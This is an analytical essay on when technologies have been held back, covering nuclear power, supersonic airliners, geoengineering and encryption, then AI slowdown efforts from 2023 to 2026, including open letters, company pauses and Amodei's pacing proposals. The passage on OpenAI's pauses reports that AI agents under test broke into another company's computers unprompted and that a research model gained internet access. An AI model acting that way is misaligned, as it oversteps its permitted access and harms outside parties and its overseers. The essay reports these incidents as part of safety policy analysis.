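Public funders were the main enforcers of limits on research into recombinant DNA, dangerous pathogens and mirror life. They could act without a new law, and laboratories that depended on their grants could hardly ignore them. They don't have this power over privately funded work. In the 1970s, companies mostly followed the recombinant DNA guidelines voluntarily, partly because their scientists came from the same universities as grant-funded researchers. The embryo-editing startups don't need public grants, and one of them,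 Bootstrap Bio, has considered working in Honduras, so American funders and laws might not be able to stop it.

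## Case studies: energy, aviation, climate and encryption

Power companies and aircraft makers don't depend on research grants, so public funders can't stop them as easily as they stopped virologists. But they need building sites, licences, customers and often public money. Opponents of nuclear power and supersonic airliners learned to block projects at each of these points.

### How local protests became nuclear policy

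In the early 1960s a California utility planned a nuclear power station at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco and the San Andreas fault. Local people protested, and the company gave up. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, traces the American anti-nuclear movement from such disputes to national groups like Friends of the Earth. These groups never won a national ban, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979.

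Regulators kept tightening the safety rules for nuclear plants, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the United States started building a reactor that later went into service. AI Impacts can't tell whether activists meant to price nuclear power out of the market or whether the regulator had no reason to care if plants got built.

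High costs then became hard to reverse. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Once companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, according to Korzekwa's AI Impacts essay, later titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

In Germany, opposition to a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl grew into a movement that helped create the Green Party. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of voters rejected the plan a few months after Fukushima.

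France, by contrast, expanded nuclear power. It had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government announced a huge reactor programme without any public or parliamentary debate. French opponents protested too, but with much less success, and reactors now supply about 70% of the country's electricity.

An accident seems to matter most where a strong movement is already prepared to use it. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) cites a nuclear industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". The different responses to Fukushima suggest that this is only partly true, since Germany closed its reactors and France kept its own. The number of deaths doesn't explain the response either. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, while the worst dam failure in history killed about 200,000 people and led no country to give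 up dams.

### What giving up reactors cost

AI Impacts' estimate of the American loss starts from the country's electricity use, about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. Suppose that a fifth of this came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and that better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The yearly saving would be

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion.

Coal kills about 25 people per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would prevent only about 2,000 deaths a year and save hardly any money. Either switch would also avoid $20–30 billion a year in climate damage.

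The gas figures are probably the better guide to what the United States loses now, because coal's share of its electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022. The $16 billion figure also depends on American companies being able to build reactors as cheaply as South Korean companies, which build them for about a quarter of the price. Some of those savings may not be worth copying, since South Korea's nuclear industry had a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013.

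The German figures are more reliable because they concern plants that actually closed. AI Impacts cites a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that shutting half of the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. It also caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In return, Germany avoided nuclear waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

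### Reactors for data centres

Technology companies are among the main backers of an American nuclear revival because their data centres need so much electricity, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner restarted it. Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for a closed plant in Iowa. Governments also acted in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and Belgium's parliament repealed the country's nuclear phase-out law.

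Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object in *Fission for Algorithms* that governments are undermining nuclear safety rules to win an AI race. The Carnegie Endowment warns that local opposition could delay the nuclear revival, as it delayed the first generation of reactors, because communities near the plants would bear the risks and get few of the economic benefits.

Construction is an even bigger obstacle. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost nearly $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion and began operating about seven years late. At Hinkley Point C in England, more than 7,000 design changes helped raise the cost from £17.9 billion to £35 billion at constant prices, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026). A country that has stopped building reactors may need decades to get good at it again, even though its government can change nuclear policy in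 a few months.

### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the United States to a supersonic airliner in June 1963, mainly because Britain and France were building one, the Concorde, and the Soviet Union might too. The research institute whose market estimates he used had concluded there was "no economic justification" for the aircraft. Primack and von Hippel, who tell the story in *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter from the 1970s, compare the government's reasoning to that of an arms race.

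An aircraft that flies faster than sound makes a loud bang, the sonic boom, that is heard along its whole route. To test how much of this people would tolerate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months in 1964. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. As engineers struggled to make Boeing's supersonic airliner profitable, its planned weight more than doubled, and its expected boom in cruising flight rose to about one and a half times the Oklahoma level.

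William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the planned supersonic airliner, and both were unfavourable. He kept them confidential and continued the project, saying he wanted America to keep leading the world in air transport. But by 1970 the airliner had become an election issue, and in March 1971 the House voted 215–204 and the Senate 51–46 to end its funding, according to American Heritage (2000).

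Historians disagree about why the project lost. *The Great Boomdoggle* mostly credits the campaign against sonic booms, while HistoryNet notes that the Senate mostly debated whether the aircraft made economic sense. Primack and von Hippel think that the environmental objections won the public's attention and the poor economics then settled the matter. Both explanations can be right because the margins were so small. The project would have survived the House vote if six members had switched, so removing either objection might have saved it.

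### Whether Concorde could have made money

Britain and France kept going, and Concorde is the best evidence of what Congress gave up. In 1973, Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy it. It burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as the Boeing 747, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, and oil prices were about to soar. According to *Concorde History*, the two governments spent £654 million building 16 production aircraft and recovered £278 million by selling them. They sold the last five to their own national airlines for one franc or one pound each.

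Development cost far more. In 1977 the economist David Henderson estimated that Concorde and a British programme of gas-cooled reactors had together lost about £33 billion in today's money (Kelsey 2023, *When Missions Fail*). The reactors may account for nearly half of that, judging by Soft Machines' figure in *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*.

Public objection and lack of profit are hard to separate completely, because the objection reduced the profit. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land, which left Concorde with little besides ocean routes. But Concorde struggled even over the Atlantic, where it could fly at supersonic speed and there were plenty of rich passengers. An American airliner would probably have failed too. Boeing reached much the same conclusion about a second government-backed project in the 1990s, and NASA ended it in 1998, according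 to Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST*. So Congress's restraint in 1971 mostly meant avoiding a financial loss.

The overland ban outlasted Concorde, which retired in 2003. In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it within 180 days. The agency missed that deadline, but in July 2026 it proposed lifting the speed restriction while keeping most of the protection from noise. Aircraft could exceed the speed of sound if their boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot (FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026)). That is about a twelfth of what Oklahoma City experienced, so Concorde would still have been too loud.

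Permission alone won't produce a supersonic airliner. The American company Boom Supersonic has flown a small test aircraft past the speed of sound without an audible boom on the ground, but the big engine makers declined to supply its planned airliner, Overture, so Boom has to build its own engine. The engine's core first ran in November 2026 and will go into generators for AI data centres before it goes into an aircraft, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). The chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's customers, expects Overture to miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026)).

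### Experiments on dimming the sun

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight. Volcanoes cool it in the same way, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 lowered global temperatures by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts' companion study on geoengineering, estimates that spraying would cost $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of its benefit to the world by mid-century. But a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, so it would be much less tempted to spray, and a coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with sea walls. Side effects such as reduced solar power might cost the world up to another $100 billion a year.

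Those figures assume that nothing goes badly wrong. Spraying could shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and a country that did it might be blamed for late monsoons, as Skeptical Science points out. Spraying also wouldn't stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. AI Impacts considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. Its confidence looks premature, since it also says that countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small.

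Scientists themselves discouraged research on geoengineering at first. Only one or two papers on it appeared each year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay in its favour. By 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments were much harder to arrange. British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a tethered balloon in 2012, partly because of a dispute over patents.

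A Harvard project called SCoPEx got a little further. The team wanted to eventually release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. It planned to first test its balloon over Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that the project was a "moral hazard", meaning that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions (The Harvard Crimson). The project's own advisory committee recommended suspending the flight, and the team agreed. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 (Harvey, 2024, *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*).

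SCoPEx would have released only a few kilograms of dust from a balloon, which posed little danger. Its opponents wanted to stop what might come later, and they acted when stopping it was easiest. This can leave a field stuck, because governments won't use a technology that nobody has shown to be safe, and researchers can't show that it is safe if every experiment meets the same objection. In this case, though, fairly little knowledge was lost. The experiment could have shown how particles clump together and react in the real stratosphere, but not what millions of tonnes of them would do to the monsoon.

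The climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that when responsible researchers stop, irresponsible ones have more room to act (Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). The American startup Make Sunsets had already begun releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. The Mexican government soon announced a ban. In 2025 another startup, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop particles and spraying equipment. That year the British government's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and Florida banned geoengineering altogether, as Tennessee had done in 2024. The old consensus against experiments has weakened, and no common rules have replaced it.

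### Encryption that anyone could copy

Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies needed a licence to export it, and in practice they could usually sell foreigners only software with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a computer that tries a million a second will get through them all in 13 days. With the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home, the same search would take 2⁸⁸ times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

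In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years deciding whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, his supporters got around the rules by publishing PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

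The government also tried to steer people towards encryption it could break. The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in 1993. It would scramble phone calls, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could prevent this. Each call carried a block of data that identified the key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code. About one random block in 65,536 would pass, so a user could try fake blocks until the chip accepted one. Hardly anyone bought the chip, since foreign customers didn't want the US government to be able to listen and Americans could get the encryption program PGP for free.

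Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper chip, but the government didn't lift most of the export controls until 2000. For much of the 1990s, foreign users of American web browsers got a version with weak encryption. Some websites still supported that encryption in 2015, and attackers could exploit it. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users but did little to stop determined people from getting it.

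In the late eighteenth century, Britain had similarly banned exports of textile machinery and forbidden skilled textile workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. Others smuggled out drawings and parts. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843. PGP was much easier to copy, since anyone with a modem could do it in minutes, while copying a spinning machine took a skilled mechanic months of work.

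### Sites and permissions

A nuclear plant needs land, cooling water, loans and several licences, and it takes years to build, all while opponents can see it. If a project needs ten independent approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each, its chance of getting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. SCoPEx was tiny, but it still needed a launch site, where neighbours could object. PGP needed no site, and after the first copy left the country, its spread no longer depended on any official's approval.

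Demand mattered as well. The claim that bans hold only where substitutes exist fits nuclear power and supersonic flight, since utilities could burn coal or gas and passengers could take a 747. It also fits strong encryption, for which foreign banks and shops that wanted to trade online had no good substitute. It fits geoengineering less well, because the substitute, cutting emissions, costs far more, but no country has yet been desperate enough to test the restraint. Substitutes can also lose their appeal. Gas works as well as it did ten years ago, but technology companies now want more steady, low-carbon power than they can easily get without nuclear.

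Luck also played a part. American Heritage suggests that the supersonic airliner might have survived if Boeing had been further along by 1971, with more jobs and money at stake. Boeing was behind largely because it had spent nearly two years on a swing-wing design that proved too heavy. In the meantime, the environmental movement had grown strong enough to defeat the airliner.

Most of this restraint also applied in only one country. While Germany was closing its reactors, China was building more than ten new ones. Concorde was still carrying passengers in 2003, 32 years after Congress had rejected its American rival. A later government can usually reverse an earlier one's decision, although the physical results may last longer. The owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor had left it largely intact, so it could be restarted. Germany's power companies have been dismantling their reactors,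 so a German government that wanted nuclear power back would probably have to pay for new plants.

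## Attempts to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Opponents of nuclear plants and supersonic airliners had years to organise while engineers worked on a single design. AI companies release new models every few months, and the first big campaign to slow them asked for a pause of only six months.

### Three open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signers asked every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest available, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No major company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

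Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He is probably right about laboratory research. But a slowdown also needs inspectors and agreed rules, and people could have started on those in 2023 without a dangerous model to study.

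The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The ban could last much longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but companies could keep training anything short of superintelligence. None of the leading developers has accepted the ban.

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down, but they argued that society may need the option, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down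 alone, and that the tools for doing it together don't exist.

People who wanted very different things could sign this. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must slow the race in order to survive. Another signer, the policy analyst Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The government could therefore do what Ball wanted while AI progress kept speeding up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more precisely as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability appears in a given country or worldwide.

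Signing carried little risk for most people, though perhaps some. Of the 1,134 signatories by 28 July, 267 stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Models held back and training paused

A company that withholds a model or stops a training run gives up something it could have sold. Amodei wrote that Anthropic kept Mythos from customers from February to June 2026 and likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A group on the chat platform Discord got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

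Anthropic therefore kept its word for a few months and then sold a safer version. The delay may have given other companies time to fix security holes, but it did little to slow AI development, because a company can still use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one.

OpenAI went further and stopped some training. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from its scores on practice tasks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported in mid-September that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

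OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it also paused evaluation of its most capable models, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It resumed frontier training without live internet access. Meanwhile, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

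The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI used them to fix specific faults. But the company had largely filled the gap in August by giving chips to other models, and it launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, during the second pause and minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers in November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. A company can evidently stop one model without falling behind its competitors, which makes such pauses easier to repeat but limits how much they slow AI development.

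### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, was the first detailed plan for a slowdown from the head of a leading AI company. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that agents as disobedient as those in the July incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within a year.

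He doesn't want to halt training. By pacing he means that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
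- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on such limits.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

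Anthropic could take the first step alone and promised to do so at once. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the plan. This is the clearest case so far of a rival following another company's restraint, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than delaying a model. Zvi says the companies have since withheld full access from evaluators to protect trade secrets.

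The evaluators may also not be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A contract that large would give Accenture a strong reason not to upset Anthropic. The nonprofit METR, another evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic.

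The third step would be harder to verify. Amodei cites the missile limits of the 1970s as a precedent for limiting recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles but can't show what a data centre is computing. Evaluators inside American companies could check this, but China would have to let in evaluators too.

### Five principles and a speed limit

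Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into an outline for a law. He published it on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the five principles in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a new frontier model's alignment and security when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before its release. They also report serious incidents.
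2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as help with bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company can't use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait. Safety research is exempt.
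5. **Pacing.** An agency sets thresholds of capability. It can stop companies from training or deploying a model that crosses one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no thresholds.

States could add stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Anthropic had privately sought a weaker law. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic employee said after the draft leaked that the company would revise that part. The November essay may reflect a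 real change of mind in those six weeks. It names no sponsor for the stronger law, so Congress has yet to show any interest in it.

The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. If each model helps to build the next, a new generation could eventually arrive every few weeks. A fixed wait would barely affect a company that takes a year to build each generation, but it would have a greater effect as the cycle got shorter. For now, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The table assumes that each generation is needed to build the next and that no other progress happens during the wait.

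| Wait after each new model | Most generations possible in a year | Time added over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | About a year |
| 90 days | 4 | About a year and a half |

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. On these assumptions, the legal wait would provide about that much time, and the voluntary one far less. Both figures are too high, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The exemption for safety research also leaves room for evasion, since much of what makes a model easier to control also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and hasn't said that anyone outside the company will check the 14 days.

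### The delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following.

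Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic can use part of that time to get ahead in other ways. Its smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Outsiders can't check the delay directly, since only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start. Sceptics online suggested the company had simply missed its schedule. Tech Trenches, otherwise scathing, thinks Anthropic really did delay something, because it had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a model by more than a month.

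Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

No rival is publicly known to have matched it. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the day before Amodei's essay it credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement. After the September essay, Mark Zuckerberg had told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. OpenAI published its own appeal on 30 November, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other companies to promise the same but gave no threshold, date or means of enforcement.

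### Too little, or a gift to China

Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models, in which case the 14-day waits would delay disaster by 84 days. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85.

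Häggström wants companies to stop on their own and explain why, a strategy its supporters call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it in reply. One company's stopping would probably have only a modest direct effect, because its rivals could hire its staff and serve its customers. The case for SURA rests mainly on raising awareness. Governments would find it much harder to ignore a company worth over a trillion dollars closing its main business out of fear than to ignore another essay. But the company could do this only once, and if governments still did nothing, the most worried developer would no longer be competing.

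Zvi criticizes Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason would not apply if every country paused. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause, and notes that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that AI can be built safely. In January, Amodei had agreed at Davos that a pause by everyone would be better for the world, so either his view has changed or the November essay leaves out an important qualification.

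Other critics care more about who decides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but doesn't want the companies to regulate themselves, especially the leading one. A concern raised in *The American Conservative* is that costly rules would protect large companies from new competitors. Amodei's law would partly address this by exempting small developers, but a challenger would face the full cost once it neared the frontier.

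President Trump opposed any slowdown. According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, he said it would give China an advantage and called the idea a "sick conspiracy". In his view, the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Bessent, his Treasury Secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Their case has some force against a law that binds only American companies, because Chinese companies release new flagship models nearly every month. Freedom Bunker cites one index on which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra.

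Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If they lost a full 90 days with every generation while China kept up its present speed, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. With a 60-day wait, a twelve-month lead would be gone after six. Amodei would therefore combine the speed limit with tighter export controls and less Chinese access to data centres abroad. Zvi thinks the American lead is safer than Amodei says.

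The export controls make China less likely to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the September plan an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for a slowdown it could verify, but Amodei wants to keep them.

### What governments have done

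Governments have mostly restricted who may use AI or asked for cooperation, without limiting how capable it may become. Anthropic lost customers when export controls barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable 5 in mid-2026. The controls did not stop it from training a stronger model, and by November it was selling Fable 5.2.

Congress hasn't passed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. The bill would slow AI more directly, because developers need ever more computing power, but it would also limit ordinary uses of AI. Existing data centres would keep running, so the bill's effect on training would build up gradually.

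The leading American companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to develop common safety standards. The accord also encouraged them to admit embedded evaluators. Trump rejects pacing, but the accord shows that his government will endorse some of the tools for it.

International steps have been weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within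 a year, with independent oversight, though he has no power to make them do so.

The only reported request to stop a line of AI research came from the US National Security Agency. In early December, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause. If the report is accurate, the government will ask for restraint when AI threatens its own secrets, though it has apparently not required any so far.

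### Whether progress slowed

The best public data on the speed of progress come from OpenAI, which in November published a measure called log-perplexity for 13 of its models. It shows how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If the text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave the i-th one a probability pᵢ before seeing it, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

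A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the correct token. GPT-4 scored 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. A later model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, and began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Six weeks of progress at the newer rate equals about ten months at the old one. If Anthropic is moving at a similar speed, its delay is more substantial than it looks, but the industry would also need far more such delays to return to its 2025 pace.

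The reason the line bends is less clear. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research could have produced gains all at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these explanations are right, the fast decline could end once OpenAI has caught up.

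Log-perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was much more capable. So models improved a lot while the line was flat, and its steep part may exaggerate the change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no sudden break in 2026. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

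Other evidence points to a smaller acceleration than sevenfold. After nearly three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research explained about 80% of the increase, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on messy, real work inside OpenAI has been much slower than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

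These sources disagree about how much progress has sped up, but none shows it slowing down. The pauses may still have had an effect, because progress might have been faster without them. They were also too short to stand out among 13 data points, and Anthropic's delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. There is better evidence that companies put more people on safety. OpenAI reports that its documented safety work rose 77% between January and September and grew fastest after July.

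OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies slow AI development by agreeing on a log-perplexity level they won't cross until they can monitor AI well enough, and then on further levels with further conditions. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the pace of the past few years, but takes less than five months at the pace METR measured in 2026.

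## How AI compares with the technologies that were restrained

The AI companies that paused in 2026 meant to resume within weeks or months. Some older technologies stayed unbuilt or unused for decades. In most of those cases, people had a substitute or expected the benefits to be slow or uncertain. Restraint was also easier if few actors could do the work, if they needed scarce inputs, if outsiders could see what they were doing, if the harm was visible, and if the people who had to act agreed on the danger.

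The table compares AI with six earlier technologies on these conditions. "Yes" means the condition held, which favours restraint. Strong encryption is included for contrast, because the US government tried and failed to contain it.

| | Substitute | Slow or uncertain payoff | Few actors | Scarce inputs | Observable | Visible harm | Agreed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
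| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
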